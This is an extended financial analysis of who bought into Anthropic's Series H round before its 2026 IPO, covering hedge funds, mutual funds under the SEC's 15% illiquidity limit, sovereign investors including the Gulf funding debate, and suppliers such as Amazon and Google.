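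XN's stake is the oddest because it was worth more by the IPO than everything the firm had managed in October 2025. WhaleWisdom's *XN Exponent Advisors LLC* lists total assets of about $4.5 billion for that month, mostly in listed shares, and the Anthropic stake grew to more than $5 billion. Yet Hedgeweek reported that XN's fund returned 37% in the first eleven months of 2026 and would have returned 22.4% without Anthropic. The difference would have been far larger if most of the fund had been in Anthropic. XN therefore either raised a lot of new money or held much of the stake outside its main fund. It has held investments outside the fund before on a small scale, through five private equity vehicles that CapEdge lists at $17 million to $30 million each.

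ICONIQ began by managing the fortunes of technology founders, including Mark Zuckerberg's, and later added growth funds. Its clients can leave money in one company for years and need steady returns less than a pension fund does. ICONIQ, which led Anthropic's Series F, therefore faces little pressure from the stock market.

### The less familiar participants

Anthropic quoted only the four leads in its announcement, and none of them mentioned the price. Gerstner talked about adoption by demanding customers, and Sequoia's Alfred Lin described how Claude was learning the way businesses work. The other investors' reasons mostly have to be inferred.

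Situational Awareness is the exception, because its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had published a 165-page argument for investing in AI before the fund was well known. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired after about a year, argued in 2024 that governments and investors needed to recognise how soon artificial general intelligence could arrive (Fortune, 2026). *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that the fund managed just over $1.5 billion in October 2025. By the time of Series H, it managed more than $20 billion. An investor with these views would want to own Anthropic at almost any price that left room for a large rise. The fund's purchase is therefore good evidence of Aschenbrenner's convictions, but it does little to show that the $965 billion valuation was a careful estimate.

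A group of senior partners runs Jane Street, which has no chief executive. The firm trades its own money, so it has no clients who could withdraw theirs, and it can hold a private stake for as long as the partners like. D.E. Shaw Ventures is an arm of D.E. Shaw, the hedge fund where Mehta once worked. The computer scientist David Shaw founded the parent firm in 1988, and a committee of executives now runs it. Neither firm gave a reason in Anthropic's announcement for buying in May.

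DST Global is the investment firm of Yuri Milner, who made his name by buying into Facebook several years before its IPO. It routinely invests in large late-stage rounds. DST was new to Anthropic's list of investors, but it had already invested alongside two of the Series H leads. In February 2026 it joined Dragoneer and Sequoia in a round that valued the driverless car company Waymo at $126 billion, according to F4 Fund.

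Daniel Senft's NX1 was a surprising buyer in February, since a fund that has just started trading doesn't usually want shares it can't sell. Senft may have known the company through Coatue, a former employer that led that round. Midha's AMP PBC is easier to explain as an investor because it supplies computing capacity and capital, and Anthropic needed a great deal of both.

The other participants of this kind were the venture firms General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lightspeed and NTTVC. Lightspeed had by far the largest known stake of the four, worth about $25 billion at the IPO price, according to Dina. Its stake was worth more than twice Coatue's, although Coatue ranked above it in Series H. The ranking reflects a firm's part in one round, so it can be a poor guide to the firm's total stake.

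Lightspeed also had a way to sell shares without an IPO. The Next Web's *Lightspeed is selling its OpenAI stake to a fund* reported that the firm planned to sell its OpenAI stake and four others for about $600 million to a continuation fund, and to add Anthropic shares. A continuation fund is a new fund that the firm manages itself, so it can pay clients who want their money and keep control of the shares.

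### Market discipline or a quick gain

A hedge fund that owns listed shares has to value them at the market price, so its clients soon see if it overpaid. A venture firm can keep valuing a private stake near its purchase price for much longer. On a favourable view of Series H, funds that knew they would have to use the market price within months looked at the accounts and still paid $589.01 a share. This is a reason to take the price seriously, but it applies fully to only one of the four leads, Altimeter. The other firms it fits well, Coatue, D1 and XN, were co-leads.

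A more sceptical view is that the funds only needed to believe the public would pay more in the autumn. Tech Jacks Solutions took the similar size of the leads' commitments as a sign that investors were positioning themselves for an IPO. But investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic was selling, and it may have given each lead the same amount. One law firm, Gunderson Dettmer (2026), represented all four leads and several other investors. Sharing a firm is a common way to save time and money, but it makes it harder to assume that each lead negotiated the price independently.

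The firms that bought latest were also the least suited to a quick sale, so the timing of the first purchases supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia first appeared on Anthropic's investor lists in February 2026, nine months before the IPO, but they invest mainly through long-lived funds, and Greenoaks stayed invested in Coupang for years. Altimeter and the four co-leads had bought in 2025. The hedge funds, which could sell most easily, were in this earlier group.

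The size of the purchases is some evidence of conviction. Altimeter and Greenoaks each invested $2 billion in Series H, about 11% of the money Altimeter managed and 16% of the money Greenoaks managed. A manager hoping only for a jump on the first day of trading could have risked less. But these firms have dozens of separate investment vehicles, and they may have raised part of the money from clients who asked to invest in this deal alone. In that case, those clients bore much of the risk, and the manager still earned fees.

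In April, Gerstner said publicly that Anthropic could "easily" triple its run-rate revenue and might end the year with as much as $100 billion, according to Malik (2026), in *Altimeter's Brad Gerstner Says Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Could Triple In 2026*. Someone who believed this would have thought a $965 billion valuation cheap, at less than ten times that revenue. But Altimeter already owned Anthropic shares, so Gerstner also had a reason to encourage other buyers.

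The record after the 2021 boom gives less support to the idea of market discipline. Tiger Global, which had invested more in startups than any other firm during the boom, told its clients that it would stop focusing on large companies preparing to list and would back younger ones instead. The Information linked the change to a sharp fall in technology shares over the previous three months, and reported that D1 and the smaller Octahedron had also slowed their late-stage deals. It also reported that Tiger changed its mind about deals it had been discussing with startups, and that its staff often blamed pushback from the firm's own backers. These funds had paid boom prices while listed shares were expensive, and having to answer to the market made them pull back only after prices had fallen.

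If these funds behaved the same way in 2026, their willingness to invest at a $965 billion valuation in May mostly reflected how investors valued listed technology companies that month, and those valuations could change before the IPO. This doesn't show that the funds wanted a quick gain. Funds that stop buying new stakes may still keep their old ones, and D1 had returned to late rounds by March 2025, well before an Anthropic IPO was close.

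The funds' trading after their lock-ups end would be better evidence. American rules require managers with more than $100 million in listed shares to report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The first reports to cover Anthropic as a listed company are due in mid-February 2027. If the leads hold their shares for several quarters, or buy more at market prices, the quick-gain explanation becomes hard to defend. Early selling would be harder to interpret, because a fund may still think well of the company but sell some shares because its stake has grown too large. The Series H contracts could also help, because a buyer who cared only about the IPO would have had much more reason to ask for a guaranteed minimum return at the listing than one who planned to stay for ten years.

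## Mutual fund managers and sovereign investors

Some of the money in Series H belonged to ordinary savers and some to governments. Mutual fund managers and sovereign investors are both known for holding shares for years, which companies preparing an IPO like. But savers can withdraw from most mutual funds on any working day, so how long a fund can hold its shares depends on whether its savers stay invested. GIC doesn't depend on savers in this way, because only the government of Singapore can withdraw money from it.

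### The 15% limit

Most American mutual funds are open-ended, meaning they create new shares when savers put money in and cancel shares when savers take it out. They calculate the share price once a day from the value of their holdings. Like hedge funds, they can't quickly sell private shares to pay savers who withdraw.

The SEC therefore limits how much an open-ended fund can put into illiquid investments. Under its Rule 22e-4, an investment is illiquid if the fund doesn't expect to be able to sell it within seven days without significantly changing its price. A fund may not buy more of these investments if the purchase would take them above 15% of its net assets. A fund that exceeds the limit for another reason doesn't have to sell at once, but it must tell its board and the SEC within one business day, and explain to the board how it will return to 15% or less.

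Suppose a $10 billion fund owns $1 billion of private shares, or 10% of its assets. Savers then withdraw $4 billion, and the fund sells listed shares to pay them. The private shares now make up 16.7% of the remaining $6 billion, so the fund has gone over the limit without buying anything. It can't take part in the private company's next round, and the savers who stayed own a less liquid fund than the one they chose.

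A very good investment can have the same effect. The Series H price was about 4.2 times the Series F price nine months earlier. If a $10 billion fund had put $500 million into Series F, that stake would have been worth about $2.1 billion by May. If the fund's other holdings had not changed, Anthropic would have made up 18% of the fund, and the fund could not have bought any Series H shares.

An IPO solves this problem, though not immediately. Existing holders usually can't sell until a lock-up ends, and shares locked up for months presumably still fail the seven-day test. Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2026) shows that Contrafund, one of the largest American mutual funds, owned $11.8 billion of SpaceX shares under a 180-day lock-up on 12 June, when SpaceX was newly listed. They made up 6.7% of the fund, nearly half of what the rule allows if Fidelity counts them as illiquid. Once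 a lock-up ends, the fund can sell the shares to pay departing savers, and it has room to buy into other private companies.

### How funds valued Anthropic before the IPO

An open-ended fund must value its private shares every day, even when nobody is trading them. American rules require it to estimate a fair value in good faith. It can use the price in the latest round, private sales between investors, the prices of similar listed companies and the company's own results. The Information reported that Fidelity used private sales of SpaceX shares to estimate their value. Fidelity's increases for SpaceX had matched what buyers were paying, although founders and venture capitalists had complained that mutual funds' estimates were subjective and volatile.

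Contrafund's lists give the dollar value of each holding but not the number of shares. Dividing the June 2026 values for Anthropic by the Series H price of $589.01 gives exactly 204,700 Series E shares, 602,500 Series F shares and 21,800 Series H shares. Dividing the values in Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2025) for July, and in the Fidelity list for October, by those share counts gives prices in whole cents, so Contrafund almost certainly didn't buy or sell any of its older shares between those lists and the June 2026 one.

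| Date | Contrafund's Anthropic shares | Price per share | Price in the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | $17.9 million | $87.40 | $56.09 (Series E) |
| 30 October 2025 | $113.8 million | $140.97 | $140.97 (Series F) |
| 12 June 2026 | $488.3 million | $589.01 | $589.01 (Series H) |
| 9 July 2026 | $488.3 million | $589.01 | $589.01 (Series H) |

In July 2025, before the next round had set a new price, Fidelity valued Anthropic 56% above the price of the March round. Other funds were more cautious. ARK Venture Fund valued its Anthropic shares at $59 on 31 July, according to *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)*, a Forge data page. ARK held common shares and Fidelity's Contrafund held preferred ones, but the different rights of the two classes can hardly explain a gap of almost half. Five weeks later, the Series F investors paid $140.97 a share, so both estimates were far too low.

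After Series H, Fidelity valued all its Anthropic shares at the round's price, and it was still doing so on 9 July. That was reasonable so soon after a large round. But because Fidelity took the price from a round in which it was a buyer, its valuation is not independent evidence that Anthropic was worth $965 billion.

A wrong estimate shifts money between savers. If a fund values its private shares too low, people who leave get too little and people who join pay too little. The amounts were trivial in Contrafund. Anthropic made up less than 0.3% of the fund, so even a 40% error in its valuation would have moved the fund's price by only about 0.1%.

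The same error would have mattered much more in the Tema Photonics & Optical ETF, a $19 million exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade on an exchange all day). *Anthropic Is the New SpaceX for ETF Issuers* reported that Tema had put 12% of the fund into Anthropic through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the shares. A 40% error in valuing that stake would have moved the fund's price by more than 4%. Tema said it had paid more than the last round's price but less than buyers were paying in private sales, and that it would value the stake at cost until the IPO. The 15% limit also applies to exchange-traded funds, so Tema had little room to buy more.

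Hardly any fund went that far, but many had a small position. Morningstar's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic* found that 114 funds owned SpaceX before it listed, and that Anthropic was the next most widely held of the three companies. In *Why Seeking Anthropic Exposure Via a Fund or ETF Probably Isn’t Worth*, Shannon (2026) advised savers against buying a fund just to own Anthropic, because the positions were small and the valuations already high.

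### Capital Group, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price

Capital Group, a Los Angeles firm that manages roughly $3 trillion, had no known stake in Anthropic before it co-led Series H. Its purchase is therefore cleaner evidence than the repeat investors' purchases that a careful buyer thought the price was fair. (It may have owned a small stake that Anthropic never mentioned.)

Capital Group's rank in the round is weaker evidence of conviction than Greenoaks's. If Capital Group invested $2 billion, the reported minimum for the leads, that would be less than 0.1% of the money it manages, while the same sum was about 16% of what Greenoaks managed. Anthropic also had a reason to give Capital Group a prominent place, because other mutual fund managers would soon decide whether to buy in the IPO and many would notice the name.

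Fidelity had invested earlier, taking part in Series E in March 2025, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. *How Fidelity Built Its Anthropic Bet* (Welch, 2026) calls it an early investor. Fidelity's Contrafund held Series E and F shares that were worth $475 million by June 2026 and had cost about $96 million, if the fund paid the round prices.

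Contrafund's Series H purchase was tiny by comparison, at $12.8 million, or about 0.007% of a fund worth about $177 billion. The June list also shows no Series G shares, though it may omit a holding of less than about $9 million. Fidelity runs many other funds, and some of them may have bought far more in May. But Fidelity's place among the significant investors did not mean that Contrafund, its best-known fund, had made a large bet at $965 billion. Contrafund had made its main investment, also a modest one, when Anthropic was worth less than a fifth as much.

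T. Rowe Price, a Baltimore firm that manages a great deal of Americans' retirement money, appears on Anthropic's list twice, as T. Rowe Price Associates and T. Rowe Price Investment Management. The two have had separate research teams and fund managers since 2022, so they should have decided separately whether to invest. Yet both dropped off the list in February and returned in May. Either they reached the same view each time, or something else, such as how many shares Anthropic offered them, determined the outcome for both. Retirement savers add money every payday and rarely take it out all at once, so T. Rowe Price's funds are somewhat steadier owners of private shares than the right to daily withdrawals would suggest.

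### Baillie Gifford and closed-ended funds

Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh partnership, invested $1.5 billion in Anthropic over Series F, G and H, according to Faisal, citing TechCrunch. Lillian Li, who leads the firm's American growth investments, had studied Anthropic for almost two years before the first purchase. The firm wanted to see strong revenue and what it called "compelling gross margins" before investing.

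Several of the funds it manages are investment trusts, British closed-ended funds with a fixed number of shares that trade on the London Stock Exchange. Savers who want to leave sell their shares to somebody else, so the trust doesn't have to sell anything to pay them. The American 15% limit doesn't apply to these trusts, and the difference shows in how much they own. The trusts' figures below come from *The funds that already own Anthropic*, published by Fidelity International, which is separate from the Fidelity that invested in Series H.

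| Fund | Type | Anthropic's share of assets | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baillie Gifford US Growth | Closed-ended | 9% | 22 September |
| Schiehallion | Closed-ended | 8.3% | 31 October |
| Scottish Mortgage | Closed-ended | 4% | 30 September |
| RIT Capital Partners | Closed-ended | 1.7% | 30 June |
| Monks | Closed-ended | 1.5% | 30 September |
| Fidelity Contrafund | Open-ended | 0.3% | 9 July |

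Baillie Gifford manages all of these trusts except RIT, which J Rothschild Capital Management runs. Even at Monks, Anthropic's share of assets was about five times what it was at Contrafund. Some of this difference must come from the managers' preferences, because Contrafund had far less than 15% of its assets in Anthropic and could have bought more.

Savers bear the risk that comes with the trust's freedom, because the price of its shares depends on supply and demand and can fall well below the value of what it owns. Those who sell at a bad moment take the loss themselves, whereas savers leaving an open-ended fund get the full estimated value and leave the illiquid shares to everybody else. Such a trust needs an IPO less than a mutual fund does, but it still benefits from one, because a market price gives outsiders less reason to doubt the value of its holdings.

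A trust is not entirely safe from impatient owners either. If its shares trade far below the value of its assets, an outside investor can buy enough of them to press for a sale or a return of cash. Saba, an American hedge fund, tried to replace the board of Baillie Gifford US Growth in early 2025, but the other shareholders rejected the proposal.

### Why mutual fund managers matter to an IPO

Mutual fund managers are among the largest buyers of newly listed shares, mainly because they have so much money to invest. To put 1% of its $3 trillion into Anthropic, Capital Group would have needed $30 billion of shares. That is more than a third of the shares on sale in a record IPO, and no manager could expect to get that many. Buying in a private round lets a manager build part of its holding early, and gives the banks running the IPO a buyer that already knows the company and may want more.

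A manager also has a reason to own the shares before index funds do. An index fund copies a published list of companies, so it normally buys a new company's shares when the index adds them, whatever the price. If many index funds have to buy at once, they may push the price up, which benefits existing shareholders.

In Anthropic's case this advantage was small at first. Many indexes count only a company's free float, the shares that the public can trade. *'IPO and beyond'* (Chong, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares in the IPO. That was a little over 5% of the company, so an index that counts only those shares would treat a $1.5 trillion company as if it were worth about $81 billion. McCann (2026), in *What Anthropic's IPO Means for Your Index Fund*, expected little near-term effect on most index funds and thought that the lock-ups would determine the long-term effect. The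 free float grows as lock-ups end, so index funds will have to buy more at about the time when the Series H investors become free to sell.

Active managers, who choose their own shares, feel some of the same pressure. Savers compare their returns with an index, and a manager who owns no Anthropic falls behind if the shares do well. Fidelity International notes that some managers may buy a company only to stay close to an index that includes it, so a mutual fund's purchase doesn't always mean its manager thinks the price is low. Fisher (2026) reported in *Did Your ETF Buy Anthropic?* that a few managers of active exchange-traded funds bought in on the first day, without waiting for an index to add it.

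SpaceX's listing gives companies a reason for caution about whether mutual funds will hold what they buy. On 12 June, Contrafund owned $480 million of SpaceX stock with no lock-up marked against it, in addition to locked-up shares that it couldn't sell. By 9 July, it still had the locked-up shares, but the other holding had disappeared from the Fidelity list or had shrunk to less than about $9 million. Those other shares were only about 4% of Contrafund's SpaceX stake, and Fidelity may have moved them to another of its funds. But if Contrafund sold them, one of the best-known long-term investors in America sold nearly all the shares it was free to sell within a month of the listing.

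### GIC, Temasek and MGX

Sovereign investors don't have to keep cash ready for savers who want to withdraw their money. GIC reports its results over 20 years. The Singaporean government can spend part of the expected long-term return on its reserves, but this spending is slow and predictable, so GIC can hold a private company for as long as it likes. It needs an IPO less than Contrafund does, and no SEC rule limits its private stakes to 15% of its assets.

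GIC was slow to invest in Anthropic. Faisal reported that it researched the company throughout 2024 and acted only after Chris Emanuel, its head of technology investments, met Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, in early 2025. Rao showed Emanuel that better models were bringing in more business customers. GIC first invested in Series F that September, at two and a half times the price Series E investors had paid in March. Emanuel recalled that the coding tool Claude Code was new at the time but already popular with developers.

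GIC invested more than $4.5 billion over Series F, G and H and owned about 1% of Anthropic after the IPO, according to a person familiar with its finances whom TechCrunch cited. At the IPO price, 1% was worth about $15 billion, more than three times what GIC had paid. Money invested in Series H had grown by only about 40%, so a good part of the $4.5 billion must have gone into the two earlier, cheaper rounds, which therefore produced most of GIC's gain.

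On 20 November, the day after trading began, Emanuel wrote on LinkedIn that GIC was one of Anthropic's largest investors and would remain one. "We invest across multiple rounds, through the IPO and beyond," Chong quoted Emanuel as saying. Emanuel added that GIC was using its global network to help Anthropic expand. The promise to remain a large investor was easy to make, because existing holders usually can't sell one day after an IPO, and it doesn't bind GIC. But GIC had bought in every round after its first.

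Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, is a company that owns its investments outright, while GIC manages money for the government. Temasek holds large stakes in Singaporean companies, including Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS, and shares abroad. Anthropic did not say how much Temasek invested in Series G or Series H.

Temasek's best-known technology mistake was investing $275 million in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after its founder's firms had misused customers' money. Temasek said it had spent about eight months examining FTX before buying, and it wrote off the whole sum. FTX had itself been a large early investor in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers later sold that stake to pay its creditors. A sovereign investor's research can miss a fraud, which limits the comfort an outsider can take from it. That risk was smaller with Anthropic,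 which would have to publish a detailed S-1 within months, but research doesn't protect a buyer from paying too much.

Abu Dhabi set up the much younger MGX in 2024 to invest in AI, with the state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Like GIC, MGX doesn't face investor withdrawals, although an oil state may want its money back when oil prices fall. MGX's stake has been more controversial than GIC's because of who controls the money.

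### The dispute over Gulf money

Anthropic had once been stricter about Gulf investors. CNBC reported that when FTX's bankruptcy managers were selling its Anthropic shares in early 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. It did not rule out the whole region, and a company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of the nonvoting shares.

In July 2025, Wired reported on a message to staff from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators. His reasons were mostly competitive. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without some of it. He thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult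 principle to run a business on.

Amodei also set out several of the objections. One was hypocrisy, since he had argued publicly that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Another was that investors can gain influence without formal rights. A company that expects to need an investor again in its next round may hesitate to refuse that investor's other requests. Amodei also worried about a race to the bottom, in which AI companies compete for Gulf money by offering ever closer ties.

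Amodei wanted purely financial investments and still opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf, arguing that authoritarian governments should not control powerful computing. In the message, he proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise on those terms, and refusing if investors asked for more. Anthropic's share structure helps limit investors' influence, because the company can issue shares that generally carry no vote, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of its board.

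Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, among the significant investors in Series F that September, and MGX followed in February. By May 2026, the argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money had become much weaker. The company was turning away investors with billions to spend, so it could surely have filled Series H without MGX. It may have had other reasons to let MGX in. For example, investors in private companies often have the right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage, and MGX may have had that right. The strong demand also weakened the objection about influence, because a company has little to fear from an investor it can easily replace. Qatar's fund was not on the May list.

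American law gives foreign investors another reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, made up of several government departments, can recommend that the president block a foreign purchase that threatens national security. It can review even a small stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a part in important decisions. A purely financial investor gets none of these, so the committee usually can't review its stake. The committee keeps its cases confidential, and Anthropic mentioned no review when it announced Series H, so outsiders can't tell whether officials examined any of the three sovereign investors' purchases.

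Since the IPO, Anthropic has had much less say over who owns it. A Gulf fund that wants more shares can buy them on Nasdaq without asking, and a shareholder who dislikes Anthropic's position on data centres can sell. But Amodei feared that the expectation of future investment would make Gulf investors harder to refuse, and that expectation should matter less now that Anthropic can raise money from the public.

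## Investors that also supply, finance or do business with Anthropic

Anthropic could hardly run Claude without Amazon and Google, which both own large stakes in the company and sell it computing capacity. Three other Series H investors, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, make memory chips that this computing needs. Investors like these can profit from a round even if they overpay for the shares, so their purchases are weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than GIC's or Capital Group's.

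### How a supplier gets its money back

If Amazon pays Anthropic one dollar for new shares and Anthropic spends it on computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, the dollar returns to Amazon as revenue. Amazon (2026) reported an AWS operating profit of $16.6 billion on sales of $42.2 billion in the second quarter, a margin of about 39%. At that margin, Amazon would spend about 61 cents on electricity, equipment and staff to provide the computing, and keep about 39 cents as well as the shares.

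Each dollar of shares has therefore cost Amazon 61 cents, while GIC would have paid the full dollar. At that rate, Amazon would break even before tax on shares bought at a $965 billion valuation if Anthropic were worth only about $590 billion.

This assumes that Anthropic would not have spent the dollar at AWS without the investment. If it would have bought the same computing anyway, overpaying for the shares hurts Amazon as much as it would hurt GIC. Amazon's margin on Anthropic's contract may also be lower than the AWS average, since very large customers usually get discounts. But an investment can also bring in business worth far more than the amount invested. AllMind puts Amazon's total cash investment in Anthropic at $18 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years.

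A lender can recover its money through interest. Broadcom, which was not on the Series H list, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, according to the contracts that Rijo examined. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. A lender like this cares most about whether Anthropic can repay. Buying shares can protect the loan, because it gives Anthropic more cash and lenders are paid before shareholders if a company fails.

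A chip maker may invest in a large customer to secure demand. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so building one is less risky if the maker is confident that the customer will order its chips. It might accept a poor return on its investment in exchange for that confidence.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that customers who bought through the cloud companies' marketplaces supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google can presumably see much of that spending as it happens, along with how heavily Anthropic uses their machines, while a fund has to ask for such information. Their investments are therefore good evidence that Anthropic was growing fast, but weaker evidence that $589.01 was the right price for a share.

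### Amazon and Google

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum Anthropic must spend with three cloud companies, whether or not it uses the capacity. The stakes in the table come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Company | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year | Stake after the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
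| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 13.4% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 14.6% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Not known |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic has separately agreed to buy computing capacity based on Google's own AI chips for 2028 to 2031, which it expects to cost another $125 billion to $150 billion.

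Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that two of Anthropic's suppliers had also promised it further financing. Google had promised up to $20 billion, which Anthropic could request until December 2030 if it met revenue targets and conditions in its computing contracts. Amazon had promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion. Anthropic can draw each step once Amazon has delivered a set amount of computing capacity, which Anthropic then has to pay for. Amazon's financing is therefore nearly circular, although Anthropic may spend the money on anything it likes.

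The filings also show that Google's $10 billion and the $5 billion from Amazon's April agreement bought Series G-2 shares, an addition to Series G at February's valuation. Amazon then used an option to invest another $5 billion in Series H, according to its quarterly report, which AllMind quotes. It presumably paid the full $589.01 a share, like the other investors. Google may have done the same, because it had promised $30 billion of further financing in April and only $20 billion of that remained by the time of the S-1. If so, the two companies paid full price for the $15 billion that Anthropic counted in the round, and the lower-priced shares they had bought a few weeks earlier were separate from it.

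Google owned about 14% of Anthropic before the IPO, according to court documents cited by Fortune. Google's contract caps its stake at 14.99% and Amazon's contract caps its stake at 12%, though each company can waive its cap. Amazon's stake was above 12% after the IPO, so either Amazon waived its cap or the contract measures ownership differently. Both companies hold shares that generally carry no vote.

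The cap had also stopped Amazon from turning all of its old loans into shares. Zinner reported that $6.2 billion of these interest-free loans were still outstanding. Since Amazon had lent only $8 billion in this way, the 163 million low-priced shares that Forge lists in Series H were probably reserved for the loans, and Amazon did not receive most of them in May. At maturity, Amazon could recover the loans by withholding money it owed Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts. An ordinary investor can't do this because it doesn't owe Anthropic anything. Amazon converted notes into shares when Anthropic listed.

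An outsider would have struggled to identify all these ties in May. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended S-1 with its partners' own filings and found 18 business or financial ties, only four of which were named by both sides. Google's parent, Alphabet, refers to Anthropic as "a private company". Even the S-1 leaves Amazon and Google out of its sections on principal shareholders and related parties, because the rules for those sections count voting shares.

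### How the Series H price raised Amazon's profit

Before the IPO, most of Amazon's stake in Anthropic had no market price. American accounting rules let a company carry such shares at cost and revalue them when similar shares from the same issuer sell at a new price. Series H set a new price, so Amazon could record its gain of about $50.5 billion on Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter.

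The shares Amazon already held in March and its new Series G-2 shares account for all but about $3.4 billion of the gain. The rest may come from notes Amazon converted during the quarter.

Amazon's shops, advertising and cloud division together made an operating profit of $27.5 billion for the quarter. Its net income more than tripled from a year earlier to $62.6 billion. Amazon also booked $15.9 billion of tax in the first half of the year, mainly because of the increases in its Anthropic investment (Thrift, 2026, *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings*).

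For each dollar Amazon put into Series H, the round's price added about ten dollars to the reported value of its other Anthropic shares, so Amazon had an obvious reason to welcome a high price. If Amazon had been the only buyer, the gain would have been very weak evidence of Anthropic's value, because Amazon could have raised the reported value of its existing shares by overpaying for a few more. But the four lead investors negotiated the price, and none of them sells cloud computing.

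None of the gain was cash, and in the year to June Amazon spent $7.6 billion more on its operations, buildings and equipment than it took in. The gain also depended on a new funding round. In the third quarter, when there was none, Amazon adjusted the value of the preferred stock by only $39 million. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon's net income that quarter fell 2.4% from a year earlier, which the company blamed mainly on having no gain like the $9.5 billion one it recorded on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Such gains can also reverse, and Thrift recalls that a fall in the value of Amazon's stake in the electric truck maker Rivian helped push Amazon into a net loss for 2022.

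By the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion. It valued its preferred stock at $56.40 a share and its notes at $79.44 a share, adjusted for the share split before the IPO, although both would convert into the same kind of share. The values differed because of the accounting method: Amazon re-estimated the value of the notes every quarter, taking the expected IPO into account, while the value of the preferred stock stayed close to the last round's price.

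Anthropic had to value the same notes as a debt, and arrived at $70.91 a share. Cape Fear Advisors found that the two companies' totals for the same day differed by $15.7 billion. Neither figure was an independent check on the Series H price, because one followed from the round itself and the other was an estimate by a company with a large interest in the result.

### The memory makers

Anthropic called Micron, Samsung and SK hynix "strategic infrastructure partners" and said the relationships would help it expand its computing reliably. It didn't mention any orders or say how much the three invested. The partnerships show a business motive for investing, but there isn't enough information to tell how much of the money the three could expect to earn back.

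Anthropic's spending also reaches the three memory makers less directly than it reaches Amazon. Anthropic gets most of its capacity from cloud companies and other suppliers under long-term hosting or leasing contracts, so the memory it uses is usually in machines that another company bought. Only part of what Anthropic spends on rented computing goes to memory, and the three makers compete for that part.

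They could still gain from helping Anthropic grow, because more demand for AI computing means more demand for memory from everyone who builds the machines. Anthropic had its own reason to want them as shareholders. It depends on rented machines, so it suffers if the companies that supply them can't get parts, and in July Amazon listed the unpredictable supply of memory chips among the risks to its forecasts. The suppliers' shareholdings don't entitle Anthropic to any chips, but they may help when a supplier decides which customers' machines to serve first.

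Micron bought more shares at the IPO alongside other suppliers, but Samsung and SK hynix were not among them. Micron's second purchase makes it less likely that its first was a token gesture. Without the amount of either purchase, it is hard to conclude more.

### Blackstone, Brookfield and a customer

The Series H announcement named Blackstone and Brookfield only as investors. Both manage money for pension funds, insurers and other large clients, and both own data centres. Brookfield is also a large owner of power stations. Firms like these might finance the buildings and electricity Anthropic needs.

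Blackstone has a direct tie to Anthropic through its part in an enterprise AI services company that the two announced together. If that company does well, Blackstone profits from businesses adopting Claude, whatever happens to Anthropic's share price. It didn't need to buy Series H shares to earn that profit, though already knowing Anthropic as a partner may have made it more willing to invest. Its purchase, like its earlier ones, is probably more like a fund's than like Amazon's.

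Brookfield has no known contract with Anthropic, so its purchase is best read as a financial investment. Brookfield's other assets would benefit if AI companies needed more electricity, but so would many other investors' shares in power companies. That general interest in AI doing well is a much weaker tie than a contract under which Anthropic must pay the investor.

Jane Street, by contrast, is a customer, and the S-1 includes a case study of it. If a customer overpays for the shares, it can't recover the money through sales to Anthropic. It also knows from daily use how good the product is. If anything, Jane Street's purchase is slightly better evidence about the business than a purchase by a fund that had never used Claude.

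### The $26 billion private placement in November

Suppliers were even more visible in the IPO. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners had bought 313 million Class N shares for about $26.0 billion. They bought the shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, at the same price of $83 each. The private and public sales totalled $119.5 billion, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, and these seven companies supplied about 22% of that total. Hyperscalers supplied a similar proportion of Series H, 23%.

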